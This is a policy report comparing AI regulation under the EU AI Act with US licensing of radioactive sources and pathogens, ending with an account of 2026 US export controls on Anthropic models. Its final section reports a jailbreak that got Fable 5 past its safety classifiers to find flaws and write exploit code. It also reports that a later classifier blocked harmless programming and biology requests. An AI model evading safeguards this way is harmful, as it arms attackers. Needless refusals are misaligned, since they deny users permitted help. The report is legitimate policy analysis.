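The maker still depends on the provider, since an update to the model could change the rankings. A separate annex of the Act covers the documents that downstream companies receive, according to the EU's agency for safety at work (EU-OSHA, 2024). The Omnibus now also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. A supplier that fails to make this agreement can be fined. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose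 model.

An employer might also paste the applications into an ordinary chatbot instead of using the hiring tool. Under the Act, someone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on the tool maker's duties. The chatbot's developer must then supply documents, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Every developer therefore has a reason to put this restriction in its terms of use. The employer is unlikely to compile a technical file, and an authority is unlikely to find out.

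### Why legislators added a layer for models

The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. A chatbot with no specific intended purpose could have fallen outside the high-risk rules, and companies building on it would have had to vouch for a component they could not examine. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups. The December 2023 compromise imposed some documentation duties on providers of all general-purpose models and reserved heavier duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that arises from the most advanced capabilities, could have large effects on public health, safety, security or society, and can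 spread through the products built on the model.

The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when training adjusts the weights. Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. Meta's later Llama 3.1 405B comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and a developer can argue that a larger one is harmless. These options soften the usual objection to compute thresholds, that compute is a poor guide to danger.

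Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A voluntary 2025 code of practice names the main risks as help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and large-scale manipulation. Developers can rely on the code to show compliance, but the Omnibus notes that such codes, unlike technical standards, do not create a presumption of conformity.

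Fine-tuning can fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that alters someone else's model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The altered version of Qwen that Howard described took far less.

Under the model rules, the developer judges its own model, and the Commission may check afterwards. This differs from product certification because no one certifies a model before release and models carry no CE mark. It also differs from possession licensing because the Act does not restrict who may hold the weights.

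### Should the law regulate the model, the use or the developer?

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues against regulating at model level. Software for hiring and software for lending both make decisions about people, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation can cover them. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, which raise unrelated concerns such as unsuitable content, leaks of a client's secrets and security holes. These uses share mostly technical properties, like the model's size and compute, which reveal little about any of the harms. Rules for the model therefore cover many uses but address each only superficially.

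Testing has the same problem. Evaluators can test a hiring tool on held-out applications with known outcomes. For a general-purpose model, they test abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. The results poorly predict how the model will perform in real work because that depends so much on later instructions and fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also warn that companies will dodge rules about technology. EU law restricted crops altered by recombinant DNA, a method of inserting genes, so seed producers turned to causing random mutations with radiation and chemicals, which may be at least as risky. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and consequences instead. They would allow rules on the technology itself only as a last resort, when rules on uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule exceed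 its costs. They think catastrophic misuse of general-purpose models could meet these conditions.

*AI Is Not A Product*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, also starts from the generality of the models but reaches the opposite conclusion. Leicht argues that product rules lead regulators to judge each harm in isolation. The teaching ability that makes a model a good tutor for children can also help a criminal learn, and a regulator who sees only the crime will restrict the tutor too. He thinks liability has the same fault, since a company can't offset one injury against all the people it has helped. He also argues that each industry and interest group will demand rules against the harm it knows best, until developers face a patchwork. He cites the AI Act's overlapping general, risk-based and sectoral requirements as an example.

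Leicht has three further objections. As AI agents act more independently, it becomes harder to trace their actions to a decision by a user or developer. Some harms come from many products together, which he compares to the possible effect of smartphones on teenagers' mental health, which no review of a single phone or app would have caught. Product rules also miss models that a company uses only internally. He would instead regulate what goes into AI, through transparency duties and rules for the companies that build it and control over who gets computing power and models. He accepts that this would let some preventable scams, job losses and crimes happen.

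The hiring tool is a hard case for Leicht. Testing the tool would help an applicant it rejects because of a foreign name, but a rule about the developer's conduct or computing power would not. The trade-off he worries about hardly arises here, because correcting the ranking does not require a weaker model. He also overstates the general point about trade-offs, since the FDA can make them for toxic cancer drugs. As Wang and colleagues also argue, regulators cannot make such trade-offs when a product has no particular purpose, which is a reason to regulate the uses that do have one.

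Internal deployment is a harder case for Wang and colleagues. If a developer's own staff use an unreleased model to write the company's security software, there is no customer and no sectoral regulator, and the damage may be done before the consequences are visible. Their exception for catastrophic risks could cover this, but it is difficult to apply because they want evidence that a harm is plausible, while conceding that catastrophes have little or no historical data. They would also rely on obstacles outside AI. A would-be bioweapons maker needs materials and a laboratory as well as a model's advice, so governments can screen orders for biological material. That is sensible for biology, but a hacker needs no laboratory, and a model can now carry out much of a cyberattack itself.

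Legislators' own changes to the Act lend some support to Leicht's complaint about overlap. The Omnibus moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime into the machinery law, and let the Commission drop requirements where sectoral law already gives equal protection. But overlap is a reason to simplify the use rules, and the Act's basic division holds up fairly well against both critiques. It requires testing a tool for its specific task, where it has one, and examining the model for dangers not tied to any single task. The model layer's main weakness is the one Wang and colleagues identify, that nobody yet knows how to test a model reliably apart from its uses.

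### What applied in December 2026

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did, however, postpone the high-risk duties. Fines are a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, usually whichever is higher.

| Rules | In force from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
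| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on "nudification" and AI-generated child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

Since August the Commission has been able to demand a model developer's documents, test the model, order changes and take the model off the EU market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Bloomberg, the Commission planned to open its first formal investigations, of Anthropic and OpenAI, as early as December, although an exemption for research may limit them.

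The Act's rules on models thus took effect before most of its rules on uses. The Commission can already examine the model behind the hiring tool, but the Act does not yet require the tool's maker to check the tool for bias. Rejected applicants must rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws. The product system itself caused this delay, which is odd for a law that began as product regulation. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. Without standards, makers who assess their own products have only the Act's general wording to guide them. The model rules did not depend on notified bodies or on 27 governments appointing inspectors.

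Even in December 2027, the duties will not apply to every hiring tool. If a company has lawfully sold one copy before that date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems used by public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A company could rush a tool to market in November 2027 and then avoid improving it. Few could do this for long with a tool built on a general-purpose model, because suppliers retire old models, and replacing the model would probably count as a significant change.

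The Omnibus also divided supervision. The Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter offices in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to a system. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the notified body will act for the Commission, which can dismiss it for poor work. This removes one of the weaknesses in the PIP case, the maker's choice of auditor, although the maker still pays. The hiring tool stays with a national authority because its maker and the model's provider are different companies, so different regulators will examine the tool and the model.

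### The ban on "nudification" apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or a sexual video. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

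The ban covers any system intended to make such images. It also covers a general image generator, regardless of its intended purpose, if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the law only if they set out to make the images, and providers may still develop the underlying ability. Wang and colleagues suggested filters on image generators as a case where a rule about the technology could be justified, because the images are easy to make and hard to remove once they spread. Leicht's worry about lost benefits carries little weight here because the ban does not cover images made with consent, medical uses or unrealistic art.

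Enforcement is harder. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. One morning is too soon to judge the ban, but the report also shows why inspectors will struggle to test the sites. Most seem to rely on users ticking a box to confirm that the person in the photograph has agreed. Mantzarlis and a co-author did not want to undress a real person without consent, so they uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it for its content, and six produced a nude for free. But because the picture showed no identifiable person, the test could not prove that the sites would break the law.

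A volunteer's photograph would raise a similar difficulty, because the volunteer's consent could make the result legal. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either to see fully how the sites process photographs or to have a legally protected way to test the sites with donated images. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which is open-weight. Regulators can fine a site's owner or have the site blocked, but anyone can download the weights and use them to open another site.

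## Radioactive materials and dangerous pathogens: licensing the holder

Unlike the AI Act, American law on radioactive materials and dangerous pathogens restricts who may hold them. A regulator must approve a hospital before it can lawfully receive a strong radioactive source, and a university before it can receive a vial of plague bacteria. These two systems are the most complete American examples of possession licensing, and both have run long enough to show where it fails.

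### Radioactive sources

Hospitals treat cancer with radioactive sources, and engineers use them to find flaws in welds. A source is usually a small amount of material sealed in a metal capsule. A terrorist could use one in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore licenses holders, and 40 states run their own compatible schemes under agreements with it. The NRC has issued about 2,700 licences, and those states have about 20,000 licensees (NRC, 2026).

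Applicants say which materials they want, what they will do with them and who will be responsible for radiation safety. The licence names each material and the most the holder may have at one time, and inspectors visit later to check. The controls get stricter as the quantity rises. Let *D* be the smallest amount of a material that could permanently injure someone who handled it without protection:

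| Category | Amount | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 *D* or more | As for category 2, and the holder must detect any attempted removal immediately |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 *D* | Vetted staff, national tracking, weekly checks that the material is still there, and a licence check with the regulator before each sale |
| 3 | *D* to 10 *D* | A licence, but the seller may rely on a copy of it |
| 4 and 5 | Less than *D* | Usually a licence, with lighter rules or exemptions for some products |

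Holders must report a sale or other transfer of a tracked source by the end of the next business day. The NRC and the states oversee about 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities of radioactive material.

A holder with several materials in one place adds them up:

*A*₁/*Q*₁ + *A*₂/*Q*₂ + …

Here *A* is the amount of each material and *Q* is its category 2 threshold. If the total reaches 1, the category 2 security rules apply. For americium-241, which construction companies use in moisture gauges, the category 3 threshold is 1.6 curies (a unit of radioactivity) and the category 2 threshold is 16. Ten sources of 1.6 curies in one storeroom therefore count as category 2. But each seller knows only about its own sale, and no national system tracks category 3 sources, so a dishonest buyer could collect them one at a time.

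### Fake companies and forged licences

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested the scheme several times. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how GAO investigators set up a company that existed only on paper and applied to the NRC for a licence. An examiner phoned and asked them to promise that the company would return its gauges to its office between jobs. They promised, although the company had no office, and a genuine licence arrived about four weeks after they had applied. They altered it to remove the limit on quantity and faxed it to two suppliers, and both agreed to sell. One offered twice as many gauges as they had asked for, with a discount. Together, the gauges would have held a category 3 quantity of americium.

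The investigators also applied in a state that ran its own scheme. When the examiner there said she would visit the premises first, they withdrew the application.

NRC (2007) replied that a bomb made from these machines would expose people to about as much radiation as a medical scan, and promised to visit or meet every new applicant. An independent panel pointed out that the investigators had been able to read about every check they would face in the NRC's public guidance (Government Executive, *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials*, 2008). In 2016 GAO tried again with three fake companies, and one got a licence.

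For the next test, the investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). They sent copies to two American vendors and paid the invoices. Each vendor shipped a category 3 quantity of radioactive material, which the investigators refused on delivery so that it went straight back. Better vetting of applicants could not have prevented this, because the vendors never asked the regulator whether the licence was real. A foreign vendor did ask, although no American rule required it. The state's officials saw that the licence was forged and told the FBI, which contacted GAO.

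Requiring every seller to check with the regulator seems a simple remedy, and NRC staff proposed such a rule in December 2022. In March 2024 the commissioners said they were "unable to reach a decision", and the NRC dropped the rule (Federal Register, 2024). GAO found that the NRC had taken no further action on it by March 2026. The NRC expects to finish adding features such as QR codes to its licences in early 2027.

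The NRC and GAO disagree about how much harm a category 3 source could do. When the NRC sets security rules, it counts prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which would be unlikely even with far larger quantities. GAO also counts deaths during an evacuation and the cost of cleaning up. A 2019 accident at the University of Washington involved about one curie of caesium, less than a category 3 quantity, and cost $156 million. GAO has the better argument, since the main purpose of a dirty bomb would be to cause panic and disruption.

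The NRC is now moving towards lighter rules. Its *Modernizing Requirements Relating to the Physical Protection* (2026) proposes to end the weekly checks on category 2 material, because workers handle many of these sources every day. It would also end the reinvestigation of staff every ten years, because no reinvestigation has led an employer to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement began in 2013. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for 31 March 2027. Daily handling does not always prevent theft, however. In April 2019 a technician in Arizona stole three radiography devices from his workplace, intending to release the material at a shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff.

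### Why registration of pathogens came to cover possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with ties to a white supremacist group, falsely claimed to run a laboratory and bought plague bacteria by post. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because having the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that required laboratories to register before they sent or received listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to register if it neither sent nor received any.

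In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators soon identified the strain, but the government had no complete list of the laboratories that held it. The rules on transfers also did not address people who already worked where the spores were kept. That October, the PATRIOT Act barred certain people, including those convicted of serious crimes, from having select agents. In June 2002 Congress required everyone who possessed these agents to register, whether or not they shipped them.

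A laboratory that wants to register must list the agents it will hold, the people who will have access, the work it will do and where. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which it must normally renew every three years. The FBI checks each person against criminal, immigration and other records, and a person's approval also lasts three years. The laboratory must keep an inventory, ask permission for each transfer, and report any theft, loss or release immediately. A release includes an accident that exposes a worker, such as a jab from a contaminated needle.

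The latest full figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People refused | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Thefts reported | 0 |
| Losses reported | 9 |
| Releases reported | 273 |

In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports and two findings that required urgent action.

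Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, such as staff using a vial without updating the inventory, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth case. The releases led to medical monitoring or treatment for 945 people, but nobody fell ill.

Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people. Most are places like hospital laboratories, where staff open a patient's sample before they know what is in it. Licensing does little to prevent such accidents, because nobody chose to possess the pathogen.

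The register also misses forgotten stocks. In 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of an official notice, mentions at least 100 discoveries of select agents in unregistered places since 2003. A rule proposed in January 2024 would require people to report such discoveries (Justia, 2024).

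### The approved insider and the mislabelled shipment

In 2010 the FBI and the Justice Department closed the anthrax letters case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone in sending the letters. Ivins had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

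If the FBI was right, the law that followed the attack would probably not have prevented it. The institute was an obvious candidate for registration, and Ivins needed anthrax for his job. He would probably have passed the records check, which looks for things like convictions and unlawful immigration status. An inventory would not have helped much either, because bacteria multiply and a thief needs only a trace. Rules issued in 2012 require closer assessment of people who work with the most dangerous agents, before and during their access. AI developers face a similar problem with staff who need access to the weights.

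Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, mistakenly sent laboratories live anthrax spores that it had tried to kill with radiation. The samples were meant for uses such as testing detection equipment. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that its supposedly dead sample was growing. The Defense Department eventually found that Dugway had sent live spores to nearly 200 laboratories, in every state and several other countries, over about a decade. No infections are known to have resulted.

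Dugway was a licensed holder, but dead spores do not count as a select agent, so the shipments needed no permission and the recipients did not have to register. The scheme relied on Dugway's own judgement that the material was harmless, and Dugway's tests for surviving spores were not sensitive enough. Similarly, a developer that wrongly concluded that an AI model lacked a dangerous ability, or that further training had removed one, could release the weights without anyone checking the recipients.

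### What the licences cost

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined whether the laws harmed legitimate science. The researchers counted papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, and used a common bacterium not covered by the rules as a comparison. More papers on the two select agents appeared each year after 2002, more scientists wrote them, and more institutions worked together.

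But each select agent paper came to require roughly two to five times as much federal funding. Authors also left the field faster than they did in the comparison group. The rules may not explain all of the extra cost, because Congress greatly increased biodefence spending after 2001, and some of that money went to new laboratories and teams, which take years to publish.

Registration can also be slow. At the start of 2024 the program still had 12 applications from earlier years, including two from 2019. It approved one of those two in 2024, and the other applicant withdrew. Registered laboratories needed approval for 960 changes that year, such as a new research aim or an extra room. The number of registered organisations has fallen in most years since 2015, but this is weak evidence that the rules are too burdensome, because all three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

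Security for radioactive sources is costly too. PolicyRisk's *NRC Beefs Up Rules to Shield Radioactive Materials Better* reports an NRC estimate that requiring refresher training every three years instead of every year would save about 960 licensees $70.9 million over a decade. That is about $7,400 a year per licensee for one of many requirements. A large AI company would hardly notice such sums, but a delay of several years would be longer than most models stay in use.

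### The smoke detector

Most smoke detectors contain a speck of americium-241, a radioactive material that helps them sense smoke. NRC's *Backgrounder on Smoke Detectors* says that makers and distributors need a licence but homeowners have not needed one since 1969. The regulator combines both designs by licensing the company that handles americium in bulk and then judging whether the finished product is safe for anyone to own.

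The federal rules in eCFR's *Introduction of byproduct material in exempt concentrations into products or materials* require the maker of a new type of smoke detector to test prototypes under normal and severe conditions, and to show that a user is unlikely to receive more than 5 millirem of radiation a year. Two ordinary detectors in a home give less than 0.002 millirem a year. The NRC no longer asks for prototype tests or dose estimates for the standard design, which has no more than one microcurie of americium. Courthouse News' *Smoke Detectors* attributes this partly to the fact that the design does not change. The box must carry the statement that "the purchaser is exempt from any regulatory requirements".

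The exemption is safe because each smoke detector contains so little americium. Someone would need 1.6 million detectors to collect a category 3 quantity. In the 1990s David Hahn, a teenager in Michigan, collected about 100 detectors, along with other radioactive household goods, to build a reactor at home. He contaminated his mother's shed but did not come close to making the reactor work.

A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers could fit the same arrangement. The developer would need a licence to hold the weights, a regulator would test the service, and the public would use it without a licence. This is close to the narrow, supervised service that Howard feared regulation would leave people with. The chatbot would be harder to make safe than a smoke detector. The limit on a detector's americium holds whatever the owner does with it, whereas a chatbot draws on the whole model for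 every user, and only its safeguards limit what they can get from it. The NRC can also refuse a licence for products that glow in the dark if their end uses "cannot be reasonably foreseen". A similar rule for AI would let a regulator refuse a licence for almost any general-purpose model.

### Would this work for closed weights?

Possession licensing works best when the controlled item is a scarce physical object, few people have a legitimate reason to hold it, and someone would notice if it changed hands. Model weights that a few companies keep private meet some of these conditions better than others.

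Strong radioactive sources are scarce because making materials such as cobalt-60 takes a nuclear reactor or similar equipment. Each tracked source also has a serial number. Pathogens are less scarce, since anthrax occurs naturally in soil and livestock and anyone with a sample can grow more. The weights of a frontier model are scarce at first because training costs so much, but copying them costs almost nothing, which makes them more like bacteria than cobalt. They also become less scarce as training methods improve.

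AI models most resemble these materials in how few organisations hold them. The select agent program carried out 196 inspections in a year for 230 organisations, and far fewer companies hold the most capable closed models, so a regulator could keep inspectors at each of them. Deciding which people count as holders would be harder. A developer's researchers and engineers may have access to the weights, and so may staff at the cloud companies whose data centres run the model. The select agent program approves individuals as well as organisations, and a licence for weights would have to do the same.

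The comparison with AI models is weakest for transfers. Radioactive sources and pathogens have to be physically shipped, and radiation sets off detectors at ports, whereas model weights can be sent over a network. A company can watch for weights leaving its network because the files are large. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. But an outside regulator would not know about a transfer unless the company reported it, and an inventory would not reveal a theft because the original would still be in place. For lawful transfers, the forged licences suggest that the sender should have to confirm the recipient's licence with the regulator rather than accept a copy.

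Both schemes also need a reliable way to tell what the law covers. A laboratory can identify americium or plague bacteria with a standard test, though Dugway still got it wrong for years. Regulators have no equally reliable test for a dangerous AI model.

The authorities can often recover a lost or stolen radioactive source. GAO counted more than 1,300 incidents of lost, stolen or abandoned sources in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and most of the devices were later found. A company that recovered a stolen disk of weights could not know whether the thief had kept a copy. A licence for closed weights would therefore have to focus on preventing theft, with strict limits on who can reach the files and how much data can leave the building.

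## The United States restricts Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026

Between April and August 2026, the US government gained a say over who could use the most capable AI models, although Congress has passed no law for them like the one that makes laboratories register before they can hold anthrax. Anthropic first restricted access to one of its models. The Commerce Department then used export law to bar foreigners from two newer Anthropic models, and later that month OpenAI limited a new model to organisations that the White House had approved.

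| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: selected partners | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: no customers | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic then shut out everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: over 100 American organisations. GPT-5.6: about 20 organisations | The Commerce Department for Mythos 5; OpenAI, at the government's request, for GPT-5.6 |
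| 1 July | Fable 5: the public again | The Commerce Department, which had lifted its controls the day before |
| 8 July | GPT-5.6: cleared for the public | The administration |

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at breaking into computers, but did not offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies and government bodies so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Washington think tank IAPS, calls this differential access. Anthropic, a private company, was licensing possession of the model, and no law specified which organisations it should choose.

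Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and had gone on general sale without a catastrophe. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, and well ahead of GPT-5.5. Its gain in finding flaws was unclear. Reports of new flaws rose sharply after Glasswing began, but so did spending on finding them, and Epoch AI could not separate the model's effect from that of the spending.

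### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump withdrew a draft order on AI security on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the draft would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The order he signed on 2 June reduced the limit to 30 days.

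Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes the order's procedure for assessing models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, assesses a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners" chosen jointly with the government. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

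Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order's 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, although press reports often described it as a review before public release. The order never defines "trusted partners" and sets no date by which anyone else must get the model. A developer and the government could therefore agree to keep a model within a small circle indefinitely without anyone formally refusing a licence.

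The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps. Developers might decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and the order did not specify which models it covered. The benchmark also measures only hacking. Researchers at IAPS wanted it to cover help with biological and chemical weapons too, and one of them urged the NSA to consider models that companies use internally and never plan to release.

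### A licence requirement by letter

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting both versions.

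Export law usually relies on published lists of goods, software and technology that need a licence to leave the country. The Commerce Department can also notify one company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs.

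Export law can apply inside the United States too. If a company in Ohio shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer who works there on a visa, this counts as an export to India, called a deemed export. The letter to Anthropic used the same idea. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Citizens and lawful permanent residents did not count as foreign.

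The letter relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using that power against every foreigner in the world.

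The department also had to treat using a model as receiving it. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the software itself is not transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

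Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form in which computers run a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

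Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and found the legal basis at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as information needed to develop hacking tools that export law already controls. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The department lifted the restriction a week later.

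### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic shut off both models for all customers within hours. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have worked, because the rule covered a French student in Chicago but not an American on holiday in Paris.

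Many people also use a model without having an account with its developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the rule could reach any internal tool, sales platform or automated agent that passed requests to Fable. If an American company had built Fable into its software, Anthropic would have known the company but not the nationality of each employee. Rozenshtein noted that a ban on foreign staff could also exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

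Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Fable off the market for everyone and used export law because it was available. This fits earlier reporting by the news site Axios, which quoted an official saying the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If Transformer is right, the Commerce Department in effect used a rule about who could have a product to recall it.

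### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's account, as reported by Rozenshtein. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. The official quoted by Axios gave a different reason: the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer security, perhaps within a few weeks. A better filter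 on Fable would have addressed Sacks's complaint but would not have made the government's computers more secure.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws. It considered perfect resistance to jailbreaks currently impossible for any developer. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

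After more tests, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The first statement had not mentioned exploit code.

These results come from a company that wanted its product available again, but the government has published no evidence against them. They are also compatible with Epoch AI's review. Mythos was well ahead at writing exploits in general, but the Amazon report could still have been mostly about finding flaws, with one exploit that was easy to write. A narrow jailbreak might have been an early sign of a broader one, although Anthropic says nobody had found a method that unlocked Fable's hacking abilities in general.

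Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and that he said the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the versions of Fable's safeguards from before and after the repair, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Unless they reached that view only after the letter went out, it is hard to see how their work supported the directive.

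### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on the list. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer.

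Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and an older model answered those instead. After Fable's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

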